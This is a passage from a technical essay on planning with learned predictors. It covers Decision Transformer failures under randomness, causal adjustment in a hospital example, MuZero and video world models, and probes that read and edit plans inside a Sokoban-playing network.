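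Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write out what such a model learns when it has unlimited data. With *g* for the return, it is

*P*(*a* | *s*, *g*) = *P*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*g* | *s*).

The model multiplies how often people chose an action by how often that action led to exactly the requested return, then rescales the result. This calculation does not use the action's average return, which a planner needs.

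In this example, the user could get A by asking for a return of 1, but would have to know in advance that 1 is the best average available. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also describe a choice where no target makes the model choose well. Suppose a good option returns 1 nine times in ten and a bad option returns 1 one time in ten, and both otherwise return 0. If people chose the good option only 100 times in 1,000, the records contain 90 returns of 1 from each option. With a target of 1, the model therefore picks each option half the time and averages 0.5, when it could average 0.9. With a target of 0, it nearly always picks the bad option.

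They also prove a limit on how far the results can fall short of the request. For rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε (1/α + 2) *H*².

Here ε is the largest probability that an action doesn't have its usual result, α is the share of records that achieved the requested return, and *H* is the number of steps. If every action always has its usual result, ε is 0 and the model achieves any return found in the records, which explains the success with shortest paths. For the bet on B, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.025, so the limit is 2.1. That is more than 1, the largest possible return on this scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing for this bet.

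In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argue that the standard benchmarks hid the problem because Atari games and simulated robots involve little or no chance. They tested a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player has to build a tile worth 128. The Decision Transformer reached the goal in 57 per cent of games and CQL in 70 per cent. Increasing the training data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, did not help the Decision Transformer.

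Paster and colleagues also prove that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that an attempt achieved it would not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. A return of 10 from B fails this test because the gamble succeeded in every attempt that earned 10.

Their own method, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group does not help to predict what the environment will do. It then replaces each attempt's return with the average for its group. In the example, everyone who chose B would get the label 0.5 and everyone who chose A the label 1, so a request for the highest label selects A. ESPER reached the goal in 81 per cent of games of 2048. But to form the groups it has to train a model that predicts the next state, a kind of model that the Decision Transformer had seemed to make unnecessary. The researchers warn that ESPER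 may fail where such a model is hard to learn.

The records of A and B do contain the right answer. Anyone could find it by asking for the returns that follow each action, not for the action that accompanies a given return. Rearranging the formula above gives

*P*(*g* | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*a* | *s*, *g*) × *P*(*g* | *s*) / *P*(*a* | *s*).

For a return of 10 from B, this is 1 × 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05, the true probability. The calculation needs *P*(*g* | *s*), how common each return is in a given state, which the standard Decision Transformer does not learn to predict. Chen and colleagues trained a version for the key game that did predict returns, and its forecast of success changed with events during the game. A planner could use forecasts like these to compare average returns.

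Even then, the forecasts are based on the assumption that people will keep acting as they did in the records. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls the resulting error predictor-policy incoherence. Suppose a shortcut through a market is the fastest route across a city, but most drivers who enter it then take a wrong turn. The records link the shortcut with late arrivals, so a predictor of returns will rank it below other routes, even for a driver who knows the right turn.

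The Decision Transformer also cannot in general join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another, which researchers call stitching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this inability "the central limitation". Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that it can persist even with unlimited data. They also construct a task with no randomness in which the number of attempts required grows roughly as 10 to the power of *H*/2, where *H* is the number of steps, because the training data must include whole attempts that went well. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion attempts. A planner working backwards from the last step needs only records of individual steps, which it can combine into a route that no attempt in the data followed. For people planning with a predictor, this makes forecasts of the next state more useful than forecasts of the final return.

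### When the records leave out the cause

In the bet, people could fix the plan by querying the same records in a better way. No query can fix a plan when the records omit a cause of both the action and the outcome. Plankton was such a cause in the fishery example, and a hospital example shows the problem in full.

Half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half a mild form. Doctors treat 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones. Treatment raises survival from 30 to 50 per cent in severe cases and from 90 to 95 per cent in mild ones. Among 2,000 patients, the results are:

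| Patients | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 545 (54.5%) | 1,000 | 840 (84%) |

If the records do not include severity, a predictor can learn only from the last row. It will correctly forecast a 54.5 per cent chance of survival for a treated patient and 84 per cent for an untreated one. Someone choosing a policy from those forecasts would stop treating people. But 72.5 per cent of patients would survive if everyone were treated (the average of 50 and 95), and 60 per cent if no one were (the average of 30 and 90). The forecasts are misleading as a guide to policy because 90 per cent of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with half of all patients.

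A Decision Transformer would make the same mistake. Of the 1,385 survivors, 545 had received treatment, so a model asked for survival would recommend treatment 39 per cent of the time. The doctors treated 50 per cent of patients, so asking for survival makes the model recommend treatment less often than they did, when it should recommend it more often.

If the hospital records severity, anyone can recover the right answer with the adjustment formula, which *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) illustrates with patients who take aspirin. The formula takes the survival rate within each group and weights it by the size of that group in the whole population, not among the people who happened to get treatment:

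*P*(survive | do(treat)) = Σ over *z* of *P*(survive | treat, *z*) *P*(*z*) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725.

Here *z* stands for severity, and "do" marks an action that someone chooses regardless of what would normally lead to it. The left-hand side is an interventional prediction, whereas the ordinary conditional probability, *P*(survive | treat) = 0.545, is observational.

Recording severity would not fully fix the Decision Transformer. Only 95 of the 905 mild patients who survived had been treated, so the model would still largely copy the doctors' habit and leave about nine in ten mild patients untreated, even though treatment improves their chances. The predictor's survival forecasts for each action and severity would support the better policy of treating everyone.

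### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe them as seeing, doing and imagining. In the hospital they would be:

| Level | Question | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How many treated patients survive? | *P*(*y* \| *x*) |
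| Intervention (doing) | How many would survive if the hospital treated everyone? | *P*(*y* \| do(*x*)) |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Would this patient, who died untreated, have survived with treatment? | *P*(*y*ₓ \| *x′*, *y′*) |

In the last row, *y*ₓ is the outcome that would have followed action *x*, while *x′* and *y′* are the action and outcome that actually occurred. Planning mostly requires answers to second-level questions. Pearl states in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one.

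Bareinboim and colleagues prove a precise version of this, called the causal hierarchy theorem. They represent the world as a structural causal model, a set of functions that determine each variable from other variables and from unobserved background factors. For all but a negligible share of the possible models, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. More data from the same level or more computing power would not remove this limit.

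A second hospital shows how this can happen. Its patients are all alike, its doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat, and the treatment lowers survival from 84 to 54.5 per cent. Without a column for severity, its records would look the same as the first hospital's. Yet treating everyone would save 54.5 per cent of patients in the second hospital and 72.5 per cent in the first. A network trained to forecast either set of records perfectly would learn the same probabilities, so no interpretability tool could use them to tell which hospital the data came from.

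Researchers can still draw causal conclusions from observational data, but the theorem means that they need extra information, such as which variables influence which. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Bareinboim and colleagues add that scientists who know the mechanisms themselves, as in Newtonian physics, can compute the effect of any intervention directly. Lemos and colleagues gave their network some of that knowledge, so the law of gravity they extracted from it could support new plans.

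### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Hidden causes create a further problem when a predictor's own outputs become part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and what the boxes contained, but the records do not include what the expert knew.

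The model correctly predicts that whenever the expert opens a box, it will contain the prize. Now let the model choose. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random. Then it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and forecasts a prize with certainty. The true probability is one half. The right calculation again uses the adjustment formula, averaging over where the prize might be:

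*P*(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Over many rounds this can prevent a model from learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert chose the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, and a model imitated the expert without knowing which machine was best. When the model treated its own past choices as the expert's, it settled on an inferior machine in two of three runs. When the researchers treated those choices as interventions, the model played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds of all three runs.

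The first method gets stuck because it treats its own choices as evidence about which machine is best. An expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 when it is the best as when another machine is (0.6 against 0.1). Machine 3 is only a third as likely to fail to pay out when it is the best (0.25 against 0.75). A model that counts both the choice and the failure as evidence multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6 × ⅓ = 2, so it becomes more confident in its choice even after a loss. A model that treats its choice as an intervention counts only the failure and divides the odds by three.

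Ortega and colleagues argue that asking for a high return involves a similar error. Choosing a target is an action, but the model treats the target as evidence about the world. Someone who asks for 10 from the bet on B gets the choice that would be right if they already knew the bet would pay.

One remedy is to let the model choose its own actions during training while an expert states what they would have done at each point, but this requires the expert to be available throughout. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model generally can't be trained to imitate the expert correctly from old records alone, even if the records contain every possible sequence of events. Someone also has to supply hypotheses about what the expert knew. They note that the problem is small when the observations reveal most of the hidden information. Using the model only as a microscope prevents its choices from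 affecting its later forecasts, but a person who reads out "opening box 1 leads to the prize" and acts on it will be as wrong the first time as the model would have been.

### Learning from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford, 2023) disputes a common reading of these results, that a system trained only on existing data can never learn about causes. The paper points out that passive data can be experimental rather than observational. The results in a scientific paper are still experimental results for a person who only reads about them, and for a network trained on them.

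In one experiment, a transformer was trained to imitate an expert in an artificial world with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others, then used the results to choose the intervention that would most increase a given variable. In the training data, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, although the two could be correlated because of a shared cause. In the test, E depended mainly on D.

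The trained system experimented, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than the choices of simple rules did, whether those rules relied on correlations or on the largest change seen in the experiments. In a version with ten variables, it also experimented on the right five when given a combination that had not appeared in training. Further tests showed that it could not succeed by observing without intervening.

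This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records contained interventions and the system carried out more of its own. It also avoids the problem in the two-box example. The expert there had private information, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' expert learned the causal links from experiments whose results were in the records.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The task was to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Given four worked examples covering two of these properties in the prompt, the model could handle the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. Explanations also helped agents trained on data in which the three properties always went together. Agents that learned to predict explanations about shape, for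 instance, later chose by shape when the properties no longer went together.

Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Their artificial worlds had few variables, few possible experiments and no feedback loops. The result is only partly helpful for microscope AI, because the system had learned how to find causes but still had to act to find them. People could run the experiments and type in the results, if the experiments are few and slow enough for people to keep up.

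### Which records can support a plan

The safest data come from actions that did not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. If the first hospital had assigned treatment by coin toss, half of its treated patients would have been severe cases, and the ordinary forecast for a treated patient would have been 72.5 per cent. Observational and interventional predictions are then the same, so a read-out of one can be used as the other. This was true of the random taxi routes and random Othello games. But people have to know that the actions were chosen by chance, and as the second hospital shows, they cannot learn this from a table of treatments and outcomes alone.

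Records of deliberate choices can be enough if they include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. They must also include examples of each action in each kind of situation. If doctors had treated every severely ill patient, the records would not show how such patients fare without treatment, even if they included severity. A network's forecast of how those patients would do untreated would be a guess based on other cases.

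Interpretability could help when a cause is not recorded directly but can be inferred from other data. A predictor given blood tests and scans may learn to represent the severity of a patient's illness because this improves its forecasts. A probe might then recover severity, and people could use the adjustment formula, though the probe's errors would leave some of the bias in place. If the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and wrote nothing down, and the other data don't reveal it, a probe cannot recover it from the activations. A probe also doesn't show whether severity causes the outcome or is only correlated with it, as many biomarkers are, so people need outside medical knowledge to choose what to adjust for.

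Large language models can also get evidence about interventions from text, which includes reports of trials and their methods. A read-out of what a trial found would already be an interventional prediction, at least for patients like those in the trial. But the same text contains many more informal claims about correlations, so a person using the read-out would have to find out which kind of evidence it was based on.

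If none of these sources is available, someone has to run the experiment, though it doesn't have to be an AI agent. In the first hospital, a trial of about 450 patients, with half chosen at random for treatment, would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

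## MuZero and video world models: predictors joined to a planner

Unlike the Decision Transformer, MuZero (a game-playing program) and a newer family of models trained on video each have a transition model. Search code uses the transition model's forecasts to compare sequences of actions, including untried ones.

### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the true rules of a game to look ahead, whereas MuZero has to learn a substitute for them. It consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

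- *s* = *h*(recent observations) turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers.
- (*r*, *s′*) = *g*(*s*, *a*) forecasts the reward and the next hidden state after an action.
- (*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*) gives a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value.

MuZero plays and learns in a cycle:

1. It encodes the current position with *h*.
2. It searches a tree of imagined moves. Each pass starts at the current position and favours moves with a high estimated value, moves to which *f* gives a high probability and moves that earlier passes have rarely followed. At the edge of the tree, it uses *g* to add one more state and *f* to evaluate it, then updates the average value of every move on the path.
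3. After a fixed number of passes, it plays a move that the search followed often and stores what happened.
4. To retrain, it takes positions from stored games and runs *g* along the moves actually played. It adjusts all three networks so that the forecast rewards match the real ones, the values match how the game went on, and the probabilities match how often the search followed each move.

The search usually finds better moves than *f* alone suggests, so training *f* to copy the search's moves improves *f*, which in turn improves the next search. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and beat earlier methods on a standard set of Atari games.

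MuZero is an agent from its first training game, because its networks learn to predict the results of its own play and to imitate moves that a search selected for winning. So although every part of this training is prediction, MuZero is not the kind of predictor that microscope AI requires.

### What a good planning model can leave out

MuZero's training does not require the hidden state to hold enough information to redraw the board. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) give the theory behind this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies π and a chosen set of functions *v*, if both models give the same result for

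Σ over *a* of π(*a* | *s*) [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*) ].

A Bellman update is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. A model can be wrong about anything that leaves this sum unchanged. As the sum has to be correct for more policies and value functions, fewer models qualify, until only the true model is left.

In the fishery example, the expected second catch is 9.2 tonnes after a light first catch and 3.6 tonnes after a heavy one. A model could replace the healthy and depleted stocks with two fictional stocks, one that follows a light catch and always yields 9.2 tonnes, and one that follows a heavy catch and always yields 3.6. It would still give both plans the right expected totals, so the cooperative would choose correctly. But if a lender required a second catch of at least 9.5 tonnes, the model would predict that neither plan ever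 meets the requirement. In fact, the light catch would meet it 90 per cent of the time and the heavy catch 20 per cent. A probe could not recover these probabilities, because the model doesn't contain them and doesn't need them to plan for the original goal.

A value-equivalent model can omit such information but does not have to, so a particular network may contain much more than its training required, though good play is weak evidence that it does.

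*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined whether MuZero's model at least predicts values accurately, and found that its estimates became less accurate for policies unlike those that had produced its training data. This limits how far a search can improve on the current policy, since any improved policy must differ from it. MuZero partly avoids this problem because *f* keeps the search close to familiar moves. It also keeps playing, so if an error in the model leads it to choose a bad move, the resulting loss becomes training data. A person who used a frozen copy of the model to evaluate an unusual strategy would have neither protection.

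### Planning towards a picture

Models trained without any reward are closer to what Olah had in mind. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in their paper on *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for research on these models. An encoder turns an observation into a latent state (a set of numbers like MuZero's hidden state), and a transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

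In 2025, Assran and colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a prominent video world model. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of each clip rather than their pixels. Ordinary video doesn't record a robot's actions, so a second version adds a transition model trained on recordings of a robot arm and its commands.

The user sets a goal by supplying an image of the desired result. The planner then samples many random action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, and scores each by the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal image's latent state. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats this a few times. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. The robot carries out the first action or first few, takes a new image and plans again,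 which is called model predictive control. The user can change the goal without retraining, whereas MuZero's value estimates apply to one reward.

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, tested whether the learned forecasts contribute anything. A robot might reach its goal simply by moving so that each image looks more like the next target. They took several video encoders, left them unchanged, and gave each the same small transition model and planner in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Then they replaced the trained transition model with one that had random weights and kept everything else the same. These are the successes out of 30 attempts:

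| Encoder | Images | Task | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Clean | Open drawer | 30 | 0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Clean | Close door | 28 | 27 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Artificial snow | Close door | 28 | 0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Clean | Open drawer | 14 | 0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Clean | Close door | 7 | 0 |

In four of the five comparisons, the robot never succeeded without learned forecasts. The exception was pushing a door closed with V-JEPA 2, which worked almost as well with a meaningless transition model, so success on easy tasks may not show that the forecasts are useful. With the two V-JEPA encoders, the planner also opened a window in at least 34 of 40 attempts, although the transition model had not been trained on that task. All these attempts followed intermediate images from an expert's run, which help much more than a single picture of the goal.

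The same researchers used linear probes to read the object's position from the latent states. With V-JEPA 2 the average error was 9.8 millimetres, compared with 84.1 for a probe on the raw pixels. They also applied probes to imagined states to read out the object's predicted position. For V-JEPA 2 the error was 9.2 millimetres after one imagined step, 14.5 after five and 19.7 after ten. A human planner would want this kind of read-out because it gives the expected result of a chosen action in ordinary units.

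### How small errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits how much harm such errors can do. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model has the rewards right. Suppose also that for every state and action, its probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε. (Precisely, ε is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true one for any set of next states.) Then for any policy followed for *H* steps,

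| total reward in the model − true total reward | ≤ ε *H*(*H* − 1)/2,

where both totals are expected values. To see why, imagine running the model and the world side by side, matched so that they separate with probability at most ε at each transition. If they separate after the first step, up to *H* − 1 later rewards can be wrong. If they separate after the second, up to *H* − 2 can be, and so on. Adding these up gives *H*(*H* − 1)/2.

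With a 1 per cent error, the two horizons below give very different guarantees. The last column is twice the previous column because the model's estimate may be too high for the policy that the planner picks and too low for the best policy.

| Steps | Largest possible reward | Limit on error for one policy | Limit on loss from choosing the wrong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.25 | 24.5 |

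With ten times as many steps, the limit is more than 120 times as large, and at 50 steps the planner could lose almost half of the largest possible reward. This is a worst case, and replanning from new observations prevents many errors from building up. But the lemma applies only if the 1 per cent figure holds for every state and action. It would not hold for the taxi model trained only on shortest routes, so the lemma guarantees nothing about that model's detours.

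### Accurate forecasts, poor plans

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that better forecasts often do not lead to better plans, although the lemma seems to suggest they would. Developers train a transition model to forecast the next state accurately on average over their data, then use it to earn reward. A model can improve its average accuracy by forecasting a table top better while remaining wrong about the moment when a gripper touches a cup.

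In the robot experiments, for example, the error in the object's position after five imagined steps, the limit of the planner's lookahead, was 19.2 millimetres with V-JEPA 2.1 and 22.3 millimetres with VideoMAEv2. Yet on clean images the planner succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts with V-JEPA 2.1 and 35 per cent with VideoMAEv2.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that even perfect forecasts do not guarantee a useful distance to the goal. Suppose a latent state has two coordinates, and one goal lies 3 units from the current state along the first while another lies 2 units away along the second, so the second goal is nearer. Doubling every value of the second coordinate and adjusting the transition model to match leaves the forecasts exactly as accurate, but the second goal is now 4 units away and the first is nearer. Training for accurate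 forecasts therefore cannot determine which version has the right distances, and a planner that scores plans by distance needs that version.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far ahead such a score remains useful. At points along an expert's run in Meta-World, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. They used the transition model to predict the outcome of each sequence, then scored it by how close that outcome was to the state the expert reached a given number of steps later. They counted that number of steps as plannable if, on average, no more than 10 per cent of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

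With five imagined steps, the plannable range was between five and ten steps for all five encoders tested, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. A transition model with 81 times as many parameters made better forecasts but did not extend the range. Training on forecasts of several steps in a row helped up to five steps for one encoder, and longer training added nothing.

To test whether forecasting errors caused the failures, the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no such errors. They also replaced the latent distance with the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. Success still fell from 92 to 41 per cent when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was almost the same, at 40 per cent.

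This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which assumes that the planner adds up rewards over the whole task. Here the planner stopped after five steps and used distance in place of all later rewards. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to grip an object well, but a short plan that does this scores badly.

When Alrasheed and colleagues let the model imagine as far as the target, it ranked the expert's actions reliably for targets at least twenty steps away. They then let the planner control the arm through all sixteen tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

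| Steps imagined | Target | New image after each step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finished task | No | 23% |
| 5 | Finished task | Yes | 30% |
| 30 | Finished task | No | 36% |
| 30 | Finished task, same computation as 5 steps | Yes | 47% |
| 30 | Finished task, six times the computation | Yes | 52% |
| 5 | Expert's state five steps ahead | Yes | 76% |

Nearby targets helped most, but they came from an expert's run of the same task, so the expert had already solved the long-range part of the problem. The researchers say that how to obtain such targets without an expert is still an open question.

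### Learning how far away the goal is

A value function can guide a planner better than latent distance does. Sommer and Schilling trained one, which they call a critic, on recorded attempts to estimate how many steps remain before the goal. Their clearest test uses two rooms joined by a doorway, where a point just across the wall is close in a straight line but takes a long detour to reach. With goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 13.3 per cent of attempts when it used latent distance and 73.0 per cent when it used the critic. With another world model, however, using the critic lowered success on the same task from 52.0 to 49.3 per cent, and on a task with a jointed arm, distance worked better.

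They also trained a neural network to do the planning. It starts with a blank plan, imagines the result, and receives the critic's estimate and the direction in which to change each action to improve that estimate. It uses these to revise the plan and repeats the process several times. Each decision takes 9 imagined runs. The cross-entropy method takes 9,000, even with the same critic, so the reduction comes from the learned planner. On the 100-step task, the learned planner succeeded in 99.3 per cent of attempts with the first world model and 94.0 per cent with the second. It was 13 times faster than the cross-entropy method when running alone, and 67 times faster with 50 planners on one chip. But it must be retrained for every new world model and goal distance.

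A stronger planner also finds more of the model's mistakes. Sommer and Schilling examined failed attempts to move a cube and found that one world model predicted the cube would stick to the arm even when the grip had missed it. The planner had learned to choose plans that relied on this error. To correct it, they ran the planner, recorded its failures and retrained both the world model and the planner. This raised the success rate from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with one world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with the other.

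A person who searches a read-out for the best plan faces the same danger. Among thousands of candidates, the plan with the highest score is more likely than most to have scored well because of an error. Interpretability might help, because a probe for contact between gripper and cube could expose the impossible forecast before anyone acts on it. But someone would have to think to check for contact, whereas running the plan reveals the failure even if no one guessed its cause.

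### A model that people can read by design

Researchers can avoid the extraction problem by building the model out of concepts that already have names. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, did this for two small grid games. In one, a character must step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the next room without touching lava. The state is a list of statements such as "there is lava in this square", each with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. People wrote the rules for how the state changes, and the network learned only to recognise the concepts in an image. Its training labels recorded whether the character reached the goal, touched lava or opened the door in each attempt, but not where anything was.

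They compared the readable model with a version of LeWorldModel, a neural world model whose latent states they read with linear probes. With 3,200 training attempts, the board read from either model was essentially perfect for a single image. After 40 imagined steps, the readable model was still perfect, but the probes' accuracy on LeWorldModel for the moving parts of the game had fallen to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. With only 50 training attempts, it had fallen to 0.57. Probes that read the current state accurately may therefore read imagined future states poorly.

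The readable model also planned better. It solved 96.3 per cent of the hardest standard levels. The researchers also changed the game so that the door kept opening and closing. They edited the model's transition rules to match, without retraining the network, and the model solved 94.9 per cent. LeWorldModel solved 7.2 per cent of these levels, despite receiving more detailed rewards in training and a new image after every five actions.

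This comparison favours the readable model because people gave it the complete and correct rules. Andreoni and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the assumptions that the game has no randomness and that every image shows the whole state. Their result is good evidence that a readable transition model is easier to correct and reuse. But because people supplied the rules, it is no evidence that anyone could use such a model as microscope AI, to learn the rules of an unfamiliar domain. Lemos and colleagues' model of the planets balanced built-in and learned knowledge more usefully, because it left the network a law to learn.

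### Adding a planner makes an agent

A transition model does not choose actions by itself, but when a program runs it in a loop with a goal and a planner, the whole system is an agent, like the Decision Transformer and its program. Maes and colleagues similarly write that model predictive control uses the world model "directly as part of the agent".

MuZero and V-JEPA 2 are therefore evidence that prediction is a good way to build an agent, rather than examples of predictors that compete with agents. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables agents to make.

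The combination does not always beat simpler agents, either. In the sixteen robot tasks, a vision-language-action model, which maps images and an instruction directly to movements, succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts without predicting any outcomes. The planner succeeded in at most 52 per cent when it had only a picture of the finished task. Using both gave the best result, 77 per cent. The vision-language-action model proposed eight action sequences, and the world model selected the one that came closest to a nearby target. With new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because the world model had no good proposals to choose from.

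An agent built this way may still be easier to oversee than MuZero, because its goal is a picture or formula that people can inspect and replace, and its transition model was not trained to pursue anything. But it lacks the safety feature Byrnes wanted, because the planner chooses each action for its predicted consequences.

People could keep the predictor and planner but have the program plan only once and let a person decide whether to carry out the plan, as with a navigation app. The robot results give a rough idea of how much this would lower the success rate. With 30 imagined steps, success was 52 per cent when the planner received a new image after every step and 36 per cent when it received only the first. If a person had to approve each new plan instead, a typical task would require 33 approvals, which is feasible for a drawer task but not for a production line.

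A person could also choose only the intermediate targets, one every five steps, or about seven for a typical task. This fits the evidence better, because good targets helped the planner more than a larger model or more computation did. A program would still choose the movements between targets and adjust to new images, so the system would still contain an agent, but its task would be only a few steps at a time.

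## Sokoban: plans and world models read out of a trained agent

MuZero and the robot systems plan with search code that people wrote. Some agents seem to plan without such code. Researchers analyzed one of them, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and read its plans from its activations before it carried them out. But they had to start with an agent, and microscope AI is supposed to make agents unnecessary.

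### A puzzle with no undo

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may block the way for the others. The rules are simple, but the game is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

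In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban using only rewards. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Researchers call such a network "model-free" because it has no search code and no built-in transition model.

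The network is recurrent, so it carries information from one move to the next. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updates them by combining each square's numbers with those of neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, it runs through the three layers three times, then outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of future reward.

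After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for I2A, an earlier agent built to simulate the future. Its success rate on harder levels also rose by about 5 per cent when Guez and colleagues blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start, so that it could only compute. They took this as a sign of planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might behave in the same way.

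### Reading the plan and rewriting it

To settle the question, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, the probes predict the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe chooses between the four directions and "never", using only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. The researchers got the labels by letting the agent finish each level and recording what it did. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the picture of the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

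When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes a necessary arrow is missing. Over successive passes through the layers, several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

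They then wrote a different plan into the agent's activations. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and added an arrow pointing along the long route to that route's first square. With edits to the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases for the player's path and 80.6 per cent for a box's path, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's path were less reliable in the first layer, where they succeeded in 56.2 per cent of cases, compared with 31.5 per cent for random edits.

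These levels were simple and handmade. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) ran a harder test, trying to redirect single moves on standard levels. Editing the arrow for a box produced the chosen direction 49.3 per cent of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. By the same count, editing the player's arrows worked only 20.7 per cent of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements.

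The probe for boxes predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened. This could be useful because the network outputs only the next move. Without the probe, a person who wanted to see the rest of the plan would have to make or simulate each move and run the network again. With it, they could see the later moves immediately, before a box is pushed into a corner.

But the person reading the plan would also need to know when it is finished. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the arrows had an F1 score (which falls with both missed and false arrows) of 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at similar points in other games. The score then rose faster than usual while the agent walked. Giving the agent six steps without penalty at the start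 of a level eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles, which suggests that it had learned to walk in circles to gain time to compute.

### How the network builds a plan

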